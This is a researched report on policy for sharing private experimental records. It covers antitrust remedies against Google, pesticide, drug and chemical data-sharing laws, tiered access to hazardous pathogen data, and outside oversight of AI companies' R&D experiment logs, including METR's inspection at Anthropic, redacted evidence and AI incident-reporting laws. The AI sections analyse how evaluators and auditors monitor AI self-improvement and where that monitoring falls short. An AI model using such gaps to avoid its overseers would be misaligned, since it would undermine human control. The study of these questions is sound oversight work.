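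Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case. WLF's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), which summarizes a free-market legal group's brief, argues that Judge Mehta ordered sharing without evidence that it would cure any particular violation. The enforcers want a tougher remedy and have asked the court to end Google's payments to Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides requested a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google has also complained to Mehta that the enforcers are demanding more than he ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

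In Europe, Google had until November 2026 to finalise the dataset and has until January 2027 to set the price. AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the plan would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies and put trade secrets at risk. To address these risks, the Commission requires Google to remove names, addresses and other rare terms, and to put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data and pass an independent audit every year.

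### What carries over to experimental records

Neither order applies to an archive of experiments. The American order depends on proof that Google broke the law to get its position, and much of Google's data came from users its unlawful contracts brought in. A drug company that paid for its own tests has done nothing comparable. The European duty covers only search engines the Commission has designated, so extending it to laboratories would take new legislation.

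The search schemes' methods are more useful than their legal basis. A regulator could copy the use limits, yearly audits and neutral expert committee almost unchanged. It could also leave the owner's ranking models out of the order, as both schemes do. That exclusion matters less for experiments than it first appears, because a rival can put good records in a language model's prompt.

Rivals would have to pay more for experimental records than for Google's search data. Google collects that data as a by-product of a service that already pays for itself, so it loses little by charging rivals only the cost of sharing. Suppose an archive of 100,000 results cost $50 million to produce and costs $1,000 to copy. If ten rivals each pay $1,000, the owner recovers 0.02% of its costs and has little reason to run the next experiment. If the owner and its rivals split the bill equally, each pays about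 $4.5 million. Pesticide and chemicals laws already make companies share the cost of tests in roughly this way. The Commission lets Google add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when it can't recover the cost of collecting the data from its own business. For experimental records, a margin would have to be standard.

Anonymising a drug archive would also be harder than anonymising search data. A search engine can drop a rare query to protect the person who typed it, but an unusual compound is often the most valuable entry in a drug archive. A record without the compound's structure is almost useless to a ranking model, so an owner could not share useful records without revealing the compounds it wants to keep secret.

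Applicants could give away secrets too. To qualify for Google's data, a company must explain how it plans to invest and compete, and Google wanted its outside lawyers to see those plans automatically. Mehta refused in *Order* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) because the plans are sensitive. Google can request information the committee relied on only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object, and the court will settle any disputes. A biotech asking for a drug company's records would face a greater risk, since its plan might name the protein it wants to target. Companies that wanted a licence for Celera's genes had the same worry.

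Competition cases are also slow. The US government sued Google in October 2020, and six years later the data-sharing system was still being set up. If 20% of records become obsolete each year, only about a quarter of those that existed when a case began would still be useful six years later. An order would therefore have to cover new records too, which would affect the owner's future experiments more than an order limited to old ones.

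Even a well-run sharing scheme may not change much, as Allcott and colleagues predicted for Google's search data. Anyone designing a duty to share experimental records should therefore first measure how much the records improve a rival's choices.

### When rivals may pool their records

Agreements between rivals to share research data are usually lawful. Competition authorities worry mainly that the companies will learn enough about each other's plans to stop competing, or will use the shared data to shut others out.

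Some research partnerships have reduced competition. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three had met regularly to discuss the technology. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the others. Drug companies could do similar damage if a pool of experimental records showed them which diseases the others were working on and they quietly divided the diseases among themselves.

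An EU regulation, revised in 2023, automatically exempts joint research if competitors together hold no more than 25% of the relevant markets and every partner gets full access to the final results. Partners may not restrict each other's independent research in unrelated fields. Above 25%, the agreement may still be lawful, but the companies have to assess that themselves.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors advise companies that pool data to let each member see only its own information and the combined results, and suggest putting a neutral third party in charge. The AISB network fits this advice unusually well, with Apheris as the neutral party. But members can still get hints from a federated model about where another member has been working, so a pool of abandoned compounds or routine ADMET tests carries less risk than one that includes current projects.

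Under the same guidelines, a pool can harm competition if its members have much of the market and outsiders can't get data they need to compete. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), which concerned a register of borrowers shared by Spanish banks, the Court of Justice accepted such a pool provided that lenders could join on non-discriminatory terms and that it didn't reveal which bank held which loan. An outsider has a better chance against a pool than against a single owner, because it can challenge the agreement without proving that any one company is dominant. It still can't insist on joining a pool that is merely useful, and a court that found a pool unlawful might end it instead of opening it to outsiders.

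In the United States, Congress passed a law in 1984 to encourage joint research, including the collection and exchange of research information, and later extended it to joint production. Courts must weigh the benefits of such a venture against the harm instead of condemning it automatically. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not the usual triple damages. The law doesn't protect exchanges of prices, costs or marketing plans that the research doesn't need.

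Companies used to have more specific advice. Under guidelines from 2000, the agencies would not normally challenge a research partnership if at least three other independent groups had the means and incentive to do similar research. A pool of five drug companies could count its competitors to see whether it met that test. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who became its chair the next month, objected that businesses would have to guess what was allowed. In 2023, the Justice Department had already withdrawn older guidance for the health industry, which had assured companies that an information exchange run through a third party would normally avoid a legal challenge.

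The withdrawal didn't change the law. Companies can still rely on court decisions and the 1984 statute, or ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge their plan. In July 2020 the department told six companies, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, that it would not object if they shared information about their capacity to make Covid antibody drugs, as long as they did not discuss prices. Such a letter would suit a federated pool, whose members can describe exactly what each will be able to see.

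Pool members should also agree in advance on what happens when one of them leaves, because a company expelled after years of cooperation would have a much better claim under *Aspen* than one that had never been a member.

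## Laws that already make companies share test results

Regulators of pesticides, drugs and chemicals have long let companies benefit from their rivals' private test results. Companies must test these products before selling them, and lawmakers saw little point in making every rival repeat the same tests. In return, the owner of the results usually gets some years of exclusive use, a payment, or both. Regulators don't need proof that the owner abused its position, as a court would in a refusal-to-share case.

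### Pesticides

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit tests of its effects on health and the environment. In 1972 Congress let later applicants rely on earlier companies' tests if they offered to pay. The scheme mostly failed because courts treated much of the data as trade secrets, which the EPA couldn't use to judge another company's application. Congress rewrote the scheme in 1978.

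The EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* explains how the scheme works now:

1. The applicant cites the earlier studies it wants to rely on. It can choose individual studies or cite everything relevant in the EPA's files.
2. For ten years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, the applicant needs the owner's written permission. The owner can earn up to three more years by registering minor uses, such as on crops that few farmers grow.
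3. After that, the applicant can use a study without permission, but must offer to pay if the owner submitted it less than 15 years ago.
4. The EPA can approve the new product before the companies have agreed on a price.
5. If they haven't agreed within 90 days, either company can demand binding arbitration. Courts can overturn the result only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.
6. If the applicant doesn't pay, the EPA can cancel its registration. An owner that refuses to take part in arbitration loses its right to payment.

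Suppose a company submits its tests in 2020 and the EPA registers the product in 2022. Rivals need the company's permission to rely on the tests until 2032 and must offer to pay for them until 2035. After that they can rely on them for free. But a rival that cites the tests in 2033 may not know how much it will have to pay, as the law firm Taft warns in *Think Before You Cite*.

### When sharing becomes a taking

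Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the tests it gave the EPA. It argued that letting rivals rely on them, or showing them to the public, took its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. In the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the justices agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each test:

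| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Was use or disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Trade secrets would stay confidential | Possibly, if arbitration didn't cover the loss |
| After September 30, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use, then sharing | No |

Monsanto argued that it had no real choice because it couldn't sell pesticides without submitting the data. The Court replied that Monsanto knew the terms and got a valuable registration in return. The Court added that the company had kept expanding its research after 1978. This is only weak evidence that sharing doesn't discourage research, because it covers one company over a few years, when new ingredients still had ten years of protection.

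Later courts have read the decision narrowly. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report their ingredients, which the state could then publish. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit that the government could trade for property. A law that demanded a company's entire archive of test results just for staying in business would therefore be vulnerable in court, more so than one that offered the company something specific in exchange.

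Other pesticide companies challenged the arbitration, arguing that only judges should decide these disputes. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985). It reasoned that the right to payment came from the pesticide statute and didn't replace a right under state law, so Congress could choose how to settle disputes over it. The Court also called arbitration a pragmatic way to spread the cost of safety information.

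### What arbitrators have awarded

Arbitrators have little guidance on price. Congress removed the word "reasonable" from the payment rule in 1978, after the EPA admitted it didn't know how to value the data. The awards have varied widely:

| Pesticide | Who paid whom | How the arbitrators set the price | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butylate (1983) | PPG paid Stauffer | Half the testing cost, plus a royalty for reaching the market early | $1,465,000 plus 15 cents a pound for ten years |
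| Malathion (2001) | Griffin paid Cheminova | Almost equal shares of the cost, adjusted for inflation | $13,264,090 |
| Atrazine (after 2007) | Drexel paid Syngenta | Share of the market | About $4 million, with more to follow |

In the butylate case, the arbitrators estimated that Stauffer's tests had let PPG start selling about five years sooner. Coll (1986), in *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, put the likely royalties at about $14 million, which would have meant PPG paying around five times what all the tests had cost. Coll argues that Congress wanted newcomers to share only the cost of testing, and that charging for early entry restores the barrier the law was meant to remove. PPG argued that the arbitrators had used the wrong standard, but the US District Court for the District of Columbia let the award stand in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer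 Chemical Co* (1986) because the statute doesn't set a standard.

Griffin cited 118 of Cheminova's studies and asked to pay less because it had a smaller share of the malathion market. The arbitrators thought Griffin should pay almost as much as Cheminova because it had the same opportunity to compete. The arbitration took about eighteen months and included eleven days of hearings. Griffin then argued that courts had no power to enforce the award. A judge on the US District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002). Canceling Griffin's registration wouldn't have been enough, since Griffin had already been selling malathion for more than three years.

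The atrazine arbitrators used market share. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Drexel Chemical Company v. Albaugh, Inc.* (2016), Drexel and a distributor selling under its registration had a combined share of 6.3% for one group of studies and 8% for another. By 2012, Drexel had paid Syngenta about $5.6 million, including its share of later studies.

### One owner and three later users

Suppose a company spent $12 million on tests, adjusted for inflation, and three rivals rely on them one after another. If $k$ companies, including the newest, share a cost $C$ equally, each should end up bearing $C/k$. The newcomer therefore pays $C/k$, which the earlier companies divide equally among themselves.

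The first rival pays the owner $6 million. The second pays $2 million each to the owner and the first rival. The third pays $1 million to each of the other three companies. Each of the four has then paid a net $3 million.

Other methods give very different results. The last column adds a $4 million charge for early entry to each rival's equal share:

| Company | Share of sales | Equal split | Split by sales | Equal split plus early-entry charge |
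|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 60% | $3.0 million | $7.2 million | Gains $9.0 million |
| First rival | 25% | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Second rival | 10% | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | $7.0 million |
| Third rival | 5% | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | $7.0 million |

An equal split costs the smallest company five times as much as a split by sales, which might keep it out of the market. A split by sales leaves the owner paying most of the bill. An early-entry charge can turn the tests into a source of profit, and that might encourage a company to run more of them. Sales also change over time. In a 1985 case that Coll describes, arbitrators said any split by market share should use expected future sales, because past sales can be misleading.

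### Drugs

Makers of generic drugs in the United States don't pay for the original company's trials. They wait for its data exclusivity to end, which is the fixed period when rivals may not rely on its results to win their own approval. A 1984 law, the Hatch-Waxman Act, set up the system for small-molecule drugs, which include most pills:

1. The original company runs full trials, and the FDA approves the drug.
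2. A generic maker shows that its version contains the same active ingredient and delivers about the same amount into the blood at about the same speed. Usually a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them must lie between 80% and 125%.
3. The FDA relies on its earlier finding that the original drug is safe and effective. The generic maker doesn't see the full trial data.

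| Type of product | When the FDA can accept a copy's application | When it can approve the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Small-molecule drug with a new active ingredient | After five years, or four if the applicant challenges a patent | After review |
| New use or form of an existing drug that needed new trials | At any time | After three years |
| Biologic | After four years | After twelve years |

A 2010 law set the exclusivity periods for biologics. Living cells make these drugs, so no copy is exact, and a copy's maker usually has to provide more evidence than a generic maker does. Patents can keep copies of either type of drug off the market for longer. Data exclusivity doesn't stop a rival from running its own full trials and using the results to apply for approval.

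### Chemicals in the European Union

The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, makes companies cooperate before they test. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA):

1. The newcomer asks ECHA whether anyone has already registered the substance, and ECHA puts the companies in touch.
2. They submit the shared hazard data jointly, through one lead company. Each company reports its own business details separately.
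3. The newcomer pays a share of the costs of the tests it needs. Companies that handle larger amounts usually need more tests.
4. If negotiations fail despite the newcomer's best efforts, ECHA can let it refer to the existing tests. The owner can then claim a share of the cost in a national court.

Since 2016, EU rules have required companies that share test data to itemize the costs and agree on how to repay earlier members when others join. Nobody may repeat a test on vertebrate animals if the results already exist. After twelve years, other companies can use the submitted study summaries for free when they register. A company can submit some data separately if sharing would be disproportionately expensive or would reveal commercially sensitive information, or if it disagrees with the lead company's choice of studies.

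ECHA also publishes summaries of many of the tests. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and colleagues used a database built partly from these summaries to train a model that predicts nine kinds of hazard. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hazardous and harmless substances, was between 80% and 95%. This result is encouraging, but REACH mostly covers substances that companies already sell, and drug developers need predictions about molecules nobody has made yet.

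### Laboratory instruments and the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act gives the user of a connected device a right to the data it generates. A networked plate reader or mass spectrometer probably counts as one, since the Act covers industrial machinery and medical equipment. A laboratory could therefore demand the raw readings that an instrument maker keeps on its own servers, along with the information needed to interpret them. The maker may use those readings for its own purposes only if its contract with the laboratory allows it.

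Only the user, normally whoever owns or rents the instrument, can ask for the data, so rivals gain no right to anyone's archive. A biotech that mails its samples to a contract laboratory probably wouldn't qualify as a user.

The user can normally tell the maker to send data to a third party, such as a company that trains ranking models. But that right doesn't cover data from testing new substances or processes that aren't yet on the market, unless a contract permits it. Most drug and materials discovery falls under this exception. The Act also doesn't cover results that the maker's software infers from the readings, such as a proprietary estimate of which crystals a sample contains.

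The Act could help laboratories keep control of their own results and switch suppliers more easily. It won't do much for a newcomer with no results of its own.

### What a law for ranking models would need

In the pesticide and generic-drug systems, a rival benefits from the regulator's use of a company's data without needing to see them. Griffin got permission to sell malathion by citing Cheminova's 118 studies, but the citation didn't entitle it to the measurements. A ranking model needs the measurements and the conditions of each test. Members of the public can ask for health and safety data on pesticides, but the EPA can't give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

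A regulator could train the model itself and let companies query it about new candidates. This would be closer to the existing systems, because rivals would get predictions without seeing the files. The model might still reveal something about its training data, as federated models can. *Ruckelshaus* also suggests that the rule should apply only to future submissions, since companies that submitted earlier data may have relied on promises that the regulator would use it only to review products.

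Regulators' files would also be a poor sample of what companies have tried. According to the findings in *Ruckelshaus*, the average pesticide company tested 20,000 other chemicals for each active ingredient it brought to market. If it submitted data only on the one that succeeded, the regulator would have files on 0.005% of the candidates. The FDA sees more failures, because companies need its clearance before they test a new drug in people, but it rarely sees compounds that failed in early screening.

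Collecting the failures would also raise the price. Suppose the owner in the earlier example had spent another $88 million on candidates that failed. Sharing only the tests on the successful product costs each of the four companies $3 million, while sharing everything costs each $25 million. During the debate over the 1978 law, a pesticide trade association complained about "competitors who have no obligations to support the failures", according to Coll. A ranking model strengthens this objection, because the failures would be part of what competitors were getting.

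The long protection periods would also be a problem, because if 20% of records become obsolete each year, only about 11% would still be useful after ten years of exclusivity. A shorter period would leave rivals more useful records, but the owner would want more money. Arbitrators took eighteen months to price 118 malathion studies, so they would struggle to set a fair price for thousands of small records that each have a slight effect on a prediction. A standard charge per record would be quicker, but rivals would pay too much for poor records and too little for good ones.

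Finally, a government needs something to offer in exchange for the data. Pesticide makers submit data because they can't sell their products otherwise, but nobody needs a license to train a ranking model. A possible precedent is the US drug law that can give a company six more months of protection from generic competition if it runs studies in children that the FDA has asked for. Congress could offer similar extensions to companies that deposit usable records of their failed compounds. For a drug with $1 billion in annual sales, six months covers about $500 million of sales, which might persuade a company to hand over a large archive. Patients and insurers would have to wait longer for cheaper copies.

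The same trade would be harder to arrange with AI companies. US law doesn't require government approval before a company releases a model, so there is no exclusivity period to extend and no file of test results for a rival to cite.

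## Safety oversight when the records are private

Competitors want a laboratory's private records so that they can choose better experiments, but regulators, safety researchers and outside evaluators want them because the records may be the only evidence of what the laboratory knows about the dangers of its work.

Safety can be a reason to close an archive or to open it. Some results would help someone who wanted to cause harm, and secrecy keeps those results out of reach. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the laboratory's work. If software chooses the experiments and robots run them, outsiders have to read the archive to find out what the laboratory missed or decided not to report.

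Both arguments can apply to the same archive. A company guards its records according to their value to rivals, not their danger, so it may withhold harmless results and sell dangerous ones.

### Grading biological data by risk

Two 2026 papers with overlapping authors, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues) and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues), propose sorting data about pathogens into five risk levels. The level depends on how much the data would probably teach an AI model about making a virus more dangerous. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0.

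| Level | What a researcher needs | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access | Usage logs, download limits |
| 2 | A verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| 3 | Approval for the particular use | Work inside a secure computing facility |
| 4 | Screening in advance | The same facility, with stricter identity checks |

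The proposal rests on evidence that a model's abilities depend on its training data. When developers left certain viruses out of the training data for two biological models, both did noticeably worse on tasks about those viruses. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this kind of filtering on protein models and found it effective and selective, though further training may undo it (*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, 2026). Filtering therefore probably protects the public less if anyone can obtain the excluded data later, which is a reason to control that data as well.

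Researchers using data at the top two levels would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility whose staff check results before releasing them, instead of receiving a copy of the data. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way. The facility would also keep the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data. Congress would fund a shared platform for small laboratories, and user fees could cover its running costs.

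Decisions about access would work roughly like this:

1. Before collecting data, the lead scientist assigns a level, ideally with a simple tool.
2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the choice by a guaranteed deadline.
3. An independent Pathogen Data Board writes the rules and reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics.
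4. A scientist who disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board because the NIH funds much of the research it oversees. NIH committees have sometimes taken months to decide who may use genetic data, and scientists have had little chance to appeal. Existing US biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that take federal money. The proposed rules would also cover private companies, but only for new data. Companies would keep control of hazardous results already in their archives.

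*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise admires the proposal, raises one of several serious objections, that the rules might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers most of the objection, but the restrictions would still apply in the first weeks, before anyone has recognised an outbreak, and perhaps to earlier work on related viruses.

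The levels could also be wrong. They assume that the most dangerous abilities require laboratory measurements of what a virus does, but some models already predict a good deal from genetic sequences alone. If that continues, the proposal acknowledges, the framework would need revision. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, supports tiered access but writes that nobody has settled how broad the controls need to be. Controls that are too narrow may not work, while overly broad ones could slow down ordinary biology. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) describes American biological data as already "highly siloed", so new barriers could make the problem worse unless they come with shared access.

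The plan also needs other countries to adopt similar rules, since a file published in one country is available in all of them. The facility would also hold power, because it would decide who could train the best models for vaccine work. Deadlines and appeals would limit that power only if the board had enough staff to handle them.

### Safety findings in drug development

Secrecy is harder to justify for drug safety, where most findings concern harm to patients and would be of little use to a criminal. In 1980 researchers gave lorcainide, a heart-rhythm drug, to people who had just had heart attacks. Nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on a placebo. The company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and Cowley and colleagues did not publish the result until 1993. By then doctors had prescribed similar drugs to many heart patients, and a large trial had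 shown that some of those drugs increased deaths.

Laws on publishing trial results now make this less likely for tests in people, but they don't cover the animal studies that come first. According to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, companies make most of those studies public only in summary or not at all, and some are hard to find even inside the company that paid for them. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* gives two reasons for not publishing: a company may still be working on related compounds, and journals have little interest in routine reports on drugs that failed.

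The eTOX project, which started in 2010 with European public funding, tried to recover these findings. Thirteen drug companies contributed old reports, many on paper or as PDFs, and academic groups and small firms turned them into a database. It eventually held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, with nearly nine million data points, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021).

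Toxicologists use such a database mainly for read-across. Before testing a new compound, they look up what happened to animals given similar ones. If three similar compounds damaged the liver, the company can check the liver first or choose a different compound. An early analysis of 1,214 drugs and drug candidates in eTOX identified the most common harmful effects and measured how well blood tests predicted them. It is hard to know how many dangerous compounds the database has kept out of trials.

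A second project, eTRANSAFE, added results from patients to find out when harm in animals predicts harm in people. Lhasa Limited, a British organisation that develops toxicology software, held the animal data as a neutral custodian. But halfway through the project, companies had marked 91% of the data they donated as too sensitive to share even with other members.

The partners therefore explored partial sharing, in which a company would release a study's measurements but hide the compound's structure, the protein it targets, the disease and the company's own name. This would rule out read-across, which depends on the structure. But a toxicologist who came across a rare injury could still ask the owner about it in confidence through the project. The owner could also release the hidden details once the compound no longer mattered commercially, which is a reason to deposit records early.

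Control animals in a drug study don't receive the drug, so companies can share data from these animals without revealing anything about the compound. Five companies began pooling control data from four-week rat studies, hoping eventually to replace some live control animals with data from past ones. Regulators would first need several years of evidence that this works.

Even so, companies still hold a large amount of animal data in their own files, according to *PretoxTM*, a 2025 paper on software for extracting findings from toxicology reports.

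### What AI companies reveal about their experiments

AI companies' experiment logs are evidence of how fast AI is taking over AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, governments may have less time to prepare than they expect, and the earliest signs will probably be in the logs. A complete log would record whether a person or an agent proposed each experiment, how much compute it used and whether the change it tested went into the next model. An outsider could use it to estimate how much of a model's improvement came from agents' ideas.

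Companies publish summaries instead of the records. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It did not publish the experiments behind the trend, and it noted that the company's compute had also grown a lot.

In OpenAI's November follow-up, agents finished without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. Someone with the logs could check this by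 comparing the same kinds of task in both months.

Companies also measure different things. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic defines "led" as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. Comparing the 46% with the 26% therefore can't show which company has automated more.

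Internal records can also show whether a safety measure slowed research. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but computing for other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop. An outsider who knew only about the restriction would probably have overestimated its effect. OpenAI published these figures although no law required it to.

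### What an evaluator saw inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at such records so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

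METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was a 1.9-times speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement very uncertain.

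Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic is right, the records are commercially valuable, as people who fear concentrated archives would expect, and publishing them could also be a safety risk by helping every developer go faster. Readers still learned that the evidence was missing, because METR had kept the right to say whether its conclusions depended on redacted information.

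In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed after reading that version that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

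An evaluator can find problems without the logs. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind that conclusion was small and had poorly designed questions. But an evaluator can show that an argument is weak without learning whether its conclusion is true.

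### What the laws require

None of the new American laws on frontier AI gives outsiders a general right to read experiment logs.

| Rule | Main duties | Does it reach the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Not directly |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not directly |
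| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Perhaps, if auditors need them to check a claim |
| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | Unknown, and the commitments are voluntary |

SB 53 could provide indirect access to the logs. It prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general could seek the logs as evidence in a lawsuit. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Both routes depend on someone already suspecting a problem.

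Auditors may get closer to the records. According to Reuters, the Accord's deadlines apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If those standards cover only written procedures, an auditor could approve a company without reading any of its logs.

The European Union has broader powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for any information it needs to check compliance, which could include logs. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, which makes their reports hard to compare. A regulator also has to know which records to ask for.

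OpenAI has therefore published more about its experiments than these American rules require, and it says that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. It also wants to balance this against protecting proprietary information. Without a law, each company decides what to count and when to stop publishing.

### Auditing a ranking model

An auditor who inspects the ranking model but not the archive may be unable to tell whether the owner tested something and found no effect or never tested it.

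Ridge regression, the simple method described earlier, shows why. Suppose a company trains a model to predict toxicity, and each number $x_{ij}$ shows whether compound $i$ contains chemical group $j$. If no past compound contained group $j$, then $x_{ij} = 0$ in every record. The weight $w_j$ then has no effect on the prediction errors, and appears only in the penalty

$$\lambda w_j^2 ,$$

which is smallest when $w_j = 0$. So the model treats the group as if it made no difference. A group that the company tested in 5,000 compounds and found harmless would also have a weight close to zero. An auditor who has only the model can't tell those cases apart. With the archive, a simple count would be enough.

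Testing a model doesn't easily reveal blind spots caused by gaps in the company's archive. If the auditor uses results that the company held back from training, the test has the same gaps, and the model may score very well. New experiments on random compounds are better, but inefficient. If a blind spot covers 1% of the candidates, 100 random tests will miss it 37% of the time. It takes about 300 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, and a single wrong prediction in 300 would look like ordinary error.

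Such a gap can arise without anyone hiding anything, as the eTOX data show. Most studies in the early analysis lasted less than 20 days and gave the drug to rats by mouth. A model trained on them could predict the next short rat study well and still miss an injury that takes six months to appear. Pognan and colleagues add that laboratory animals are young, healthy and mostly inbred, unlike the patients who will take the drug. Only someone who knows how the company ran its studies would think to look for these problems.

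Flame, a modelling tool from eTRANSAFE, shows each prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty, the most similar compounds in the training data and the distance to them. As a partial solution, a company could reveal only the distance, which would warn users about unfamiliar compounds without giving away structures. But a rival that asked about enough compounds could work out what kinds the company had tested. Federated models risk a similar leak. The distance also can't show that an experimental condition never varied in the training data.

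An archive can also be incomplete. Since December 2016 the FDA has required companies to submit animal results for new drugs in a standard electronic format, but the format doesn't include the experts' conclusions about which findings matter. Other results are missing because a robot failed or someone chose not to record them. An auditor can look for missing results by comparing the archive with evidence such as the laboratory's purchases, instrument logs and stored samples. If 10,000 samples left the store and the archive has 9,400 results, the company should explain the other 600.

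### Inspectors, custodians and duties to keep records

Regulators could combine several kinds of oversight, and each suits a different sort of record.

| Design | Existing or proposed example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | METR's work at Anthropic | The public sees the verdict but not the evidence |
| Trusted custodian | Lhasa in eTRANSAFE, secure facilities for pathogen data | Owners may deposit little or lock what they deposit |
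| Duty to keep records | SB 53's rule on redacted documents | Nobody reads them unless another rule allows it |

On-site inspection seems best for AI experiment logs, because they are easy to copy and companies have good reason to keep them in the building. It needn't take much staff time. METR's inspection took two and a half people eleven weeks, which is about half a year of one person's work. But METR was there by agreement, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. Inspectors with legal powers wouldn't need an invitation. They would also need their own analysis tools, because the logs are too large to read by hand. METR did much of its data analysis with free tokens from Anthropic, so it relied partly on the company's own product to examine the company.

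A custodian makes more sense for records that many outsiders will use repeatedly, such as old toxicology studies or hazardous biological data. It can also keep records safe if their owner goes bankrupt. However, it gives thieves a single target, and eTRANSAFE shows that a neutral custodian isn't enough to persuade companies to share. The pathogen proposal avoids this second problem by making the rules compulsory.

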